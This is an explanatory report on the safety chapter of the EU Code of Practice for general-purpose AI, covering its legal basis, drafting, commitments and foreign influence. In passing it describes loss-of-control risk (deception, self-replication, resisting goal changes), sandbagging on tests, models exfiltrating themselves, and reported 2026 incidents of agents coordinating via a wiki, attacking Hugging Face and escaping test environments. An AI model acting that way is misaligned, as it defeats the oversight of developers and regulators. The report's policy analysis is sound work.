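# The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and its influence outside Europe

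## What the Code is and how its influence can be tested

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of rules that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help companies that develop AI models comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The third chapter, Safety and Security (the safety chapter), concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models and sets out how they should find, measure and limit the risk of large-scale harm.

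Most of those companies have their headquarters in the United States or China, so the chapter's effect depends largely on what firms outside Europe do with it. Two days after the chapter was published, Henry Papadatos wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that he expected its influence to reach well past the EU's borders. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested the same month that the chapter might indicate which norms would shape global expectations. Both were predicting the chapter's influence before any company had to apply it.

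### The legal duties behind the Code

The Code is a guide to duties that Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act impose on companies whether or not they sign the Code.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model. The provider must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers that release a model openly, including its parameters, don't have to keep the technical documentation or provide the information to those firms unless the model carries systemic risk, the AI Act's term for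 large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.

Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, adds four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure the model and its hardware against attack. The article does not specify which tests count as state of the art or how much risk is too much. The safety chapter fills those gaps, which is why a company or government outside Europe might want to borrow from it.

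Whether a model is classed as carrying systemic risk depends first on the computing power used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so falls under Article 55, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. These are single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and their total is a rough indicator of how capable the model will be. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that, for models that can generate language. The Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, providers should notify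 the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that they will cross it.

While the threshold stays at 10^25, more foreign developers come under Article 55 each year without any amendment to the law. Papadatos wrote in July 2025 that the threshold captured all of the then leading models. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of further models would soon pass it, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but had not been promised one. The Commission can change the threshold and says it is under review, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25.

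According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers its model to European customers therefore has the same duties as one in Paris.

The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it is not always clear when a model has done so. Papadatos thought that the Act excludes models a company uses only for its own AI research, and called this a crucial gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines describes a wider scope, in which the rules can apply to a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. Andrš (2026),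 in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

### Who wrote the safety chapter, and when

Independent experts, not Commission officials, drafted the chapter. The AI Office chose chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied, and divided the work among four groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the safety material. The first draft lists the chairs of those three groups alongside Oliver, Peukert and colleagues. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, led the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance. Six vice-chairs worked with them.

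A much larger group commented on the drafts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page from the drafting period, describes a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, civil-society groups, rightsholders and model providers. The providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round. The AI Office invited public bodies "from all over the world" as observers. This complicates any later claim of influence, because companies helped shape the text they would later follow and foreign officials could see the drafts months before publication.

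The plenary first met on 30 September 2024. The chairs' first draft appeared on 14 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and drew 354 written comments. The second draft, published on 19 December, reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs hoped to finish a third draft in mid-February 2025, but it did not appear until 11 March. It had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the target for the final text.

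The final text came out on 10 July. By then the chairs had cut the safety commitments to ten, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported that the Commission published its opinion on 1 August that the Code was adequate for showing compliance. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply the next day.

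Because the drafts were public, the Code could have influenced other rules before its final version appeared in July 2025. A similar rule written in January 2025 could have come from the second draft, but one written in October 2024 would predate every draft.

### What signing gives a company

A company that signs the Code (a signatory) gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance another way. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing adds that, for signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. It also says the AI Office will presume good faith if a new signatory needs time to put every measure in place. A company can leave out a chapter, but it then loses the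 benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. It can also withdraw entirely at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories then choose whether to sign the new version.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available (a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request). Only following the standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume it complies. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act's obligations. Some commentators have overstated the Code's legal effect, including Papadatos, who wrote that companies following it gain a "presumption of conformity" with Articles 53 and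 55.

A presumption of conformity would require the AI Office to assume that a company complies unless it found evidence otherwise. Without one, a signatory still has to persuade the Office. Signing gives it a clear way to show compliance and a well-disposed supervisor, but the Office could still conclude that its safeguards fall short of Article 55. Signing is therefore worth less than Papadatos supposed, which affects how much can be inferred from a company's decision to sign.

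Refusing to sign the Code does not change a company's legal duties. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission's FAQ suggests doing so with a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. In practice, a company that rejects the Code could therefore still end up comparing itself with it line by line. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does.

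Nobody could enforce any of this for the first year, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began only on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within the month (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Models that were on the market before the duties began have a further year, until August 2027 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The fines are for breaches of the Act, and departing from the Code is not in itself a breach. A company that changed its practice in the autumn of 2025 therefore did so before it could be fined, though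 it knew that fines were coming.

### The Brussels effect and four tests of influence

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed it in a 2020 book of that name. It refers to the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world through the pull of its market, without treaties or having to convince anyone. Bradford distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, a company that must follow an EU rule to sell in Europe follows it everywhere, because one procedure costs less than two. In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law, often because companies that already pay to comply want their domestic rivals to do the same.

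Papadatos predicted that global companies might find it easier to apply the Code everywhere and that later laws might draw on it. Either could happen without the other. Companies could apply the chapter worldwide even if no parliament copies any of it, and a government could copy it into rules for developers who have never sold anything in Europe.

Complying with EU law where it applies is not an example of either form of the Brussels effect. An American company that tests a model because Article 55 requires it to do so before selling in Europe is simply complying. The Brussels effect begins when the company does the same for models or markets that the Act does not cover. This line is hard to draw for AI models because a company usually trains a model once and can test it for dangerous capabilities once, so a test it ran to satisfy the AI Office also benefits users outside Europe. Bradford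 calls this non-divisibility, and it is one of her conditions for the de facto form. It applies much less to paperwork, since a company can send a report to the AI Office without sharing it elsewhere. A company can also release a model in Europe later than in other markets, or not at all.

Four tests help to tell influence from mere resemblance:

1. **Order in time.** The foreign text or practice has to be later than the version of the Code that it supposedly follows. This can rule influence out but can never establish it.
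2. **Acknowledged source.** The people who wrote the text cite the Code, or an official or executive credits it. Silence proves little, since people borrow without saying so. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had made much of this law in August 2025 and that Amodei did not mention it. His company had signed the Code, so he had every chance to know the text. Whether he took anything from it is another matter.
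3. **Shared distinctive content.** The two texts share something that few or no companies had in their own published safety policies before the Code. Papadatos observed in July 2025 that no company's policy fully covered all four of the risks that the chapter lists by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A later policy with exactly that list would be worth a second look. A later policy that merely covers cyberattacks would not.
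4. **Conduct that would otherwise have been different.** Someone did a thing, or stopped doing it, because of the Code. This is the test that matters most and the hardest to pass, because it needs a baseline: what the company did before, what it had already planned, or what similar companies did that had no reason to care about EU law.

Similar wording alone passes none of these tests. Suppose that a developer outside Europe has a document called a safety framework and publishes a report with each new model. The Code requires signatories to produce both, under nearly the same names. But Papadatos likened the first requirement to the safety policies that companies already had, and the second to the model cards (short public descriptions of a model and its test results) that they already issued. The developer's wording doesn't show which text came first, and it includes no attribution. Its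 content was already in common use before the Code existed, and the developer might well have written both documents even if the EU had never passed the AI Act.

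## What the safety chapter requires, step by step

CSET described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them. The chapter is clear mainly about procedure. Article 55 does not specify how much risk a company may accept, and the chapter provides rules for setting a limit but lets the company decide what that limit is.

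*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the European Commission publishes as the official chapter, sets out ten commitments. Signatories carry out each one through numbered measures, and four appendices contain most of the technical detail.

### The framework

Commitment 1 requires a signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. The framework must include:

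- the trigger points at which the company will run quick tests during development, such as a given amount of training compute or a widening of user access;
- its systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk that the company itself defines, and the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- a forecast, for each risk that has tiers, of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached;
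- any process by which outside parties, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model;
- who inside the company is responsible for managing risk, and how the company will update the framework.

The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Confirming the framework means obtaining whatever approvals the company's own rules require. The company must then give the AI Office access to the full, unredacted text within five business days. The same applies to every later update, which needs a version number and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

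The company must review the framework at least once every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for instance after a serious incident involving another developer's similar model. In the review, the company assesses whether the procedures suit the models it expects to have over the next 12 months and whether staff have followed them. It must record any departures from the procedures and the reasons for them.

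The company runs the quick tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Before release it must also complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

Every signatory must assess the four risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

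1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model makes such attacks or accidents easier or more damaging, for example by helping people with little training to obtain or build a weapon.
2. **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The appendix mentions deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed as possible causes.
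3. **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
4. **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must then look for other risks, starting from five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and threats to the welfare of animals and other non-humans. A risk on this longer list counts as systemic only if it meets the AI Act's definition. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A company could conclude that nothing on the longer list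 qualifies, but it cannot drop any of the four specified risks.

Appendix 1.3 lists features of a model that might create risk. Some are capabilities, such as recognising that a test is under way. Others are propensities, or tendencies, such as colluding with other models. A third group concerns the model's circumstances, including its access to tools and its number of users. For each risk it identifies, the company writes one or more scenarios describing how the harm might occur.

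Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, from sources such as research papers, incident databases and expert interviews. It tests the model, maps how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It can express the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical". After release it keeps monitoring the model.

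Appendix 3 sets stricter rules for testing. Tests must be accurate in their own setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and repeatable by others. The company must also try hard to bring out what the model can do, using at least the skill and tools of the attackers in its scenarios. If a scenario involves criminals who would retrain the model to remove its refusals, merely asking it forbidden questions would not meet this standard. The company must guard against sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum testing time for most risks and methods.

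### Independent evaluators

Independent outsiders have two separate roles, which are easy to confuse because one comes from Appendix 3.5 and the other from Measure 3.5.

Appendix 3.5 requires the company to have qualified external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model in the full assessment before release. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and must have expertise in the risk in question and proper information security. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's answers without their permission.

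A company can go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when it has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks than the earlier one, apart from negligible differences, and the company must have no reason to expect a materially different scenario or a materially greater risk. The earlier model must also have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. A developer would find this exemption hard to use for a flagship model that is more capable than its predecessors.

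Measure 3.5 covers research after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before answering) where they exist. It must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators. It also promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, if they follow certain rules, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from this measure too.

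### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, the company must define tiers for each of the four specified risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the company may add other factors, such as the model's propensities. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

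The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable. It must also build in a safety margin that allows for tests understating what the model can do, the model improving after testing, and people finding ways around the safeguards. The chapter doesn't give a figure for this margin.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go on developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Because the rule also covers development and internal use, an unacceptable result could oblige a company to stop work on a model it has not released.

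### Safety and security mitigations

Commitments 5 and 6 divide the safeguards into safety mitigations, which affect how the model behaves and who can use it, and security mitigations, which protect the model from theft and unauthorised access.

The company can largely choose its own safety mitigations, but they must suit the way it distributes the model and hold up when people try to defeat them. Examples in Measure 5.1 include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse some requests, and opening access first to vetted users. A filter on a company's own servers does little once anyone can download the model, so a company that plans an open release needs safeguards that still work on downloaded copies.

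The chapter is much more specific about security. The company first sets a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and non-state external threats, which the glossary describes as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Such groups already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", so a company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model would have to plan for that, though no measure names state attackers.

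The chapter's definition of insiders includes AI models, such as one that copies itself out of secure storage, so Appendix 4 requires sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) as well as background checks on staff. The appendix also requires the company to keep a register of every place where it stores an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that the model learns in training. The company must encrypt the parameters to at least 256-bit strength as appropriate and review who has access to them at least every six months. It may use other methods if they achieve the same objectives.

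Security duties end once the company publishes the model's parameters for download or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As downloadable models improve, more models will qualify.

### The model report and responsibility for risk

Commitment 7 requires the company to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model by the time of release. The framework describes the company's general method, and the report shows how it was applied to one model. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test,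 so that the Office can see what the model did as well as its score. The company must also provide the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation), any available reports from external evaluators, and an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Only national security law can justify redactions in the copy that goes to the AI Office. This exception could matter for American and Chinese developers, whose governments may classify some test results.

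A company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. It must update the report when something seriously weakens those reasons. For each of its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

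Commitment 8 concerns the people who make these decisions. It distinguishes four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** of the whole process, for example by a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** of the risk, which goes to executives who run research or products and therefore create it.
- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products.
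- **Assurance** that the process works, by internal audit with outside help where appropriate.

The company may organise this differently, but it is presumed to have met the measure if it follows the chapter's model arrangement in a way that suits its risks. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Finally, it must promote a "healthy risk culture", indicators of which include anonymous staff surveys and the absence of retaliation against whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification, and adds a detailed checklist for companies.

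### Serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires a company to track serious incidents involving its models and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly.

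| Result of the incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

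The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must update the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must submit a final report that analyzes the root cause. It must keep its records for at least five years.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has met these deadlines. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which thousands of its agents appeared to have used a German wiki as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). He declined to say when the report had arrived. The Commission had received no formal report of another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.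 Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The reporting commitment applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which the chapter defines to include development before release. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act itself covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that future incidents might fall outside the duty. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July incidents before they became public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. These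 private briefings show cooperation, but not that either company filed the report that Measure 9.3 requires.

### Records and publication

The last commitment requires the company to keep a detailed description of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The company must also be able to show how it reached its main decisions on risk.

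The public gets less information than the AI Office. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive material. It need not publish a report summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. A company that published nothing would have to justify that decision to the AI Office, but not to its users.

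### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented company in California, has signed the Code. Its current model is below the 10^25 threshold and has reached the first of the company's three cyber tiers. On Tuesday 25 May 2027 the company approves a training run that will cross the threshold. It has two weeks to notify the Commission and does so on Monday 7 June.

Larkfield plans to release the model on 14 September. The framework has to be ready two weeks before the release, by 31 August, and within four weeks of the notification, by 5 July, so the earlier deadline applies. Larkfield confirms the framework on Friday 25 June and has until Friday 2 July to give the AI Office the unredacted text.

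Training will not finish until August, so Larkfield has to define its tiers before it knows how the model will score. Its test consists of 20 simulated company networks. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can break into 10 of them without human help. As a safety margin, Larkfield will treat the tier as reached at 8. At Tier 2, it will offer the model's full cyber capabilities only to security firms it has vetted. In its framework, Larkfield forecasts that it will have a Tier 2 model between August 2027 and February 2028.

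In August, Larkfield's own testers get the finished model to break into 7 networks. External evaluators work from 9 August to 3 September (20 business days) and, with better tools, get it to break into 9. That result is below Tier 2 but within the safety margin, so Larkfield cannot release the model on 14 September with its Tier 1 safeguards. It restricts the cyber capabilities to vetted firms, repeats the assessment and finds the remaining risk acceptable. It releases the model on 5 October and gives the AI Office the model report the same day. If Larkfield had provided an interim report and the Office had been confident that it was acting in good faith, it could have delivered the full report as late as 26 October.

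The chapter contains no step at which the AI Office authorises a release, so Larkfield never needed its approval. The Office could still disagree and use its powers under the Act to restrict the model.

On Monday 8 November, Larkfield learns that criminals have used the model in a serious breach of a hospital's computer system. It has five calendar days to report, so the report is due on Saturday 13 November. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation as critical infrastructure, the report would have been due on Wednesday 10 November.

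### What the company decides for itself

Suppose a second company used the same 20 networks but set Tier 2 at 16. Larkfield's model, which scored 9, would be well within that company's Tier 1, and the company could have released it in September with fewer safeguards. Its tiers would be as measurable as Larkfield's and would also include one the model had not reached. The company would need to justify its choice in writing, but could do so by taking a different view of how much damage such a model might cause.

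Larkfield could also have revised its framework after the external result came in, so that Tier 2 began at 14 networks. It would have had to explain the change in the changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The revised framework would still have had to be state of the art, and the two-week limit before release might also have applied to it, though the text is not explicit on this. No measure expressly prohibits a company from raising a tier's threshold after seeing a score, but under the chapter the regulator can see that the company has done it.

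The company also chooses the size of the safety margin, decides which risks beyond the four are systemic, selects its evaluators and judges which attackers to expect. Two terms in the glossary limit this freedom. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research and technology beyond that. Because the chapter repeatedly requires methods that are at least state of the art, a company cannot defend a weak test by saying that its competitors use it too. The AI Office can compare a company's testing with the best available, but it is harder to say what a state-of-the-art amount of risk would be.

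One argument for leaving the tiers open is that methods for making these models safe are still developing, as the chapter's recitals (introductory statements that guide its interpretation) acknowledge. A score that marked a dangerous model in 2025 might mean little two years later, and a fixed limit could miss dangers the drafters had not foreseen. But the company sets its own tiers and loses money if one delays a release. Requiring companies to write the tiers down early reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

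### What a developer could adopt without an EU regulator

A developer that never sells in Europe could follow most of the chapter. The table separates the duties that a company can carry out alone from those that depend on the AI Office.

| Commitment | Possible anywhere | Dependent on the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Writing it, following it and reviewing it every year | The deadline that runs from notification; unredacted access |
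| 2 and 3. Identifying and analysing risks | Scenarios, tests, external evaluators and researchers' access | The Office's support for smaller companies |
| 4. Accepting risk | Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed | None |
| 5 and 6. Mitigations | All safety and security measures | None |
| 7. Model report | Writing and updating it | Delivery to the Office; the 15-day extension; further samples on request |
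| 8. Responsibility | All measures | None |
| 9. Serious incidents | Tracking and investigating incidents | Reports to the authorities and their deadlines |
| 10. Documentation | Keeping records and publishing summaries | Handing over records on request |

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown that the step in the first row is workable. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is based mainly on the chapter and takes the point of view of a hypothetical developer. METR placed it in the public domain, so any company may copy it.

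The duties that depend on the AI Office are fewer, but they provide most of the outside scrutiny. A developer that adopted only the middle column would set its own tiers, judge its own results and choose what to publish. External evaluators would see the model, but nobody outside the company would have a right to see the full framework or the reasons for each release. Mondaq reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information on safety covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. A company can do all three anywhere, but where EU law applies, it must also answer the AI Office's questions about them.

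Another government could fill the AI Office's role if its law required companies to report to it. That government would probably choose its own deadlines, so a foreign law with the same four deadlines for the same four kinds of harm would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

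## How much of the chapter came from the companies' own frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies before drafting of the Code began, so a later developer whose policy resembles the chapter could have copied those policies rather than the chapter.

Much of the chapter has precedents in the companies' own frameworks. These already covered thresholds for dangerous capabilities, matching safeguards, and promises to stop if the safeguards fell short. They contained much less about who inside the company checks these decisions, and very little that gave regulators or outside testers any rights.

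### From the first frameworks to the Seoul summit

The first company safety frameworks date from 2023. Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy "a first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. These frameworks consist mainly of conditional promises. The company describes a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and states in advance which safeguards it will need once a model has that capability. If it can't put them in place, it is supposed to pause.

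Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and Zhipu AI (China). Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the commitments would promote wider use of practices like its Preparedness Framework, so at least one signatory saw them as a way to spread its existing practices.

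Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Not every company kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a set of ratings from the organisation SaferAI, lists 12 companies that made the commitments and published frameworks. It lists six more that made the commitments but published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some of these 18 companies joined after the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the organisations that had been added by 7 February 2025. Only ten of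 the original 16 are among the 12 with frameworks.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks in November 2025 and that the number had more than doubled that year. The Seoul deadline is the obvious reason for the increase. Two drafts of the Code were also public by the end of 2024, so when a framework from 2025 resembles the chapter, either text could have influenced the other.

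### What the Seoul text already contained

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, and most of them have a recognisable successor in the chapter.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain them (II) | Set measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached, and justify them (4.1) |
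| Distance from a threshold | Monitor how close a model is to it (II) | Estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far (1.1) |
| Decision to stop | "In the extreme", do not develop or deploy the model (IV) | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable (4.2) |
| Roles | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI) | Assign four defined responsibilities, with staff, money, information and computing power (8.1, 8.2) |
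| Information for governments | Share details with trusted actors, including the home government, as appropriate (VII) | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework and model reports (1.4, 7.7) |
| Outside involvement | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess risks and the framework (VIII) | Describe whether and how outside input affects the decision to proceed (1.1) |

The chapter is more exact in every row, but the Seoul text is more demanding in two respects. Companies at Seoul agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, whereas a signatory of the Code can set its tiers alone. The Seoul companies also agreed to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The chapter requires companies to publish summaries only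 where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

At least one person, Yoshua Bengio, was involved with both the Seoul commitments and the Code. He welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement, adding that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, and later led the Code's group on technical safeguards. Fourteen months after the announcement, he and his fellow chairs published a text that turned most of the commitments into measures in the Code.

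The European Union did not organise the Seoul summit, so a document that follows the Seoul text, as China's commitments of December 2024 appear to do, is not evidence of EU influence, even if it closely resembles the Code. Nine of the 16 companies that originally made the Seoul commitments later signed the Code or its safety chapter, but they had already promised at Seoul to have a framework.

### Two assessments of how new the chapter was

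*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the Code companies' documents already covered. For each safety and security measure, it collects relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These documents include model cards as well as safety frameworks. For most measures, the paper presents relevant passages from at least five companies.

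This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the chapter's subjects. It is weaker evidence about what the chapter requires, because a passage can be relevant to a measure without satisfying it. For example, a statement that a company "may consider" an outside audit is relevant to a rule on audits but does not commit the company to one. Five companies are also fewer than half of those in the study, and the researchers said they were not judging legal compliance.

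The mapping study also used the third draft, from March 2025, and not the final text. Participants could still comment on that draft until 30 March, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Because the chairs then shortened the list of commitments, the study can't show which of the final measures had precedents, even though it came out on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code.

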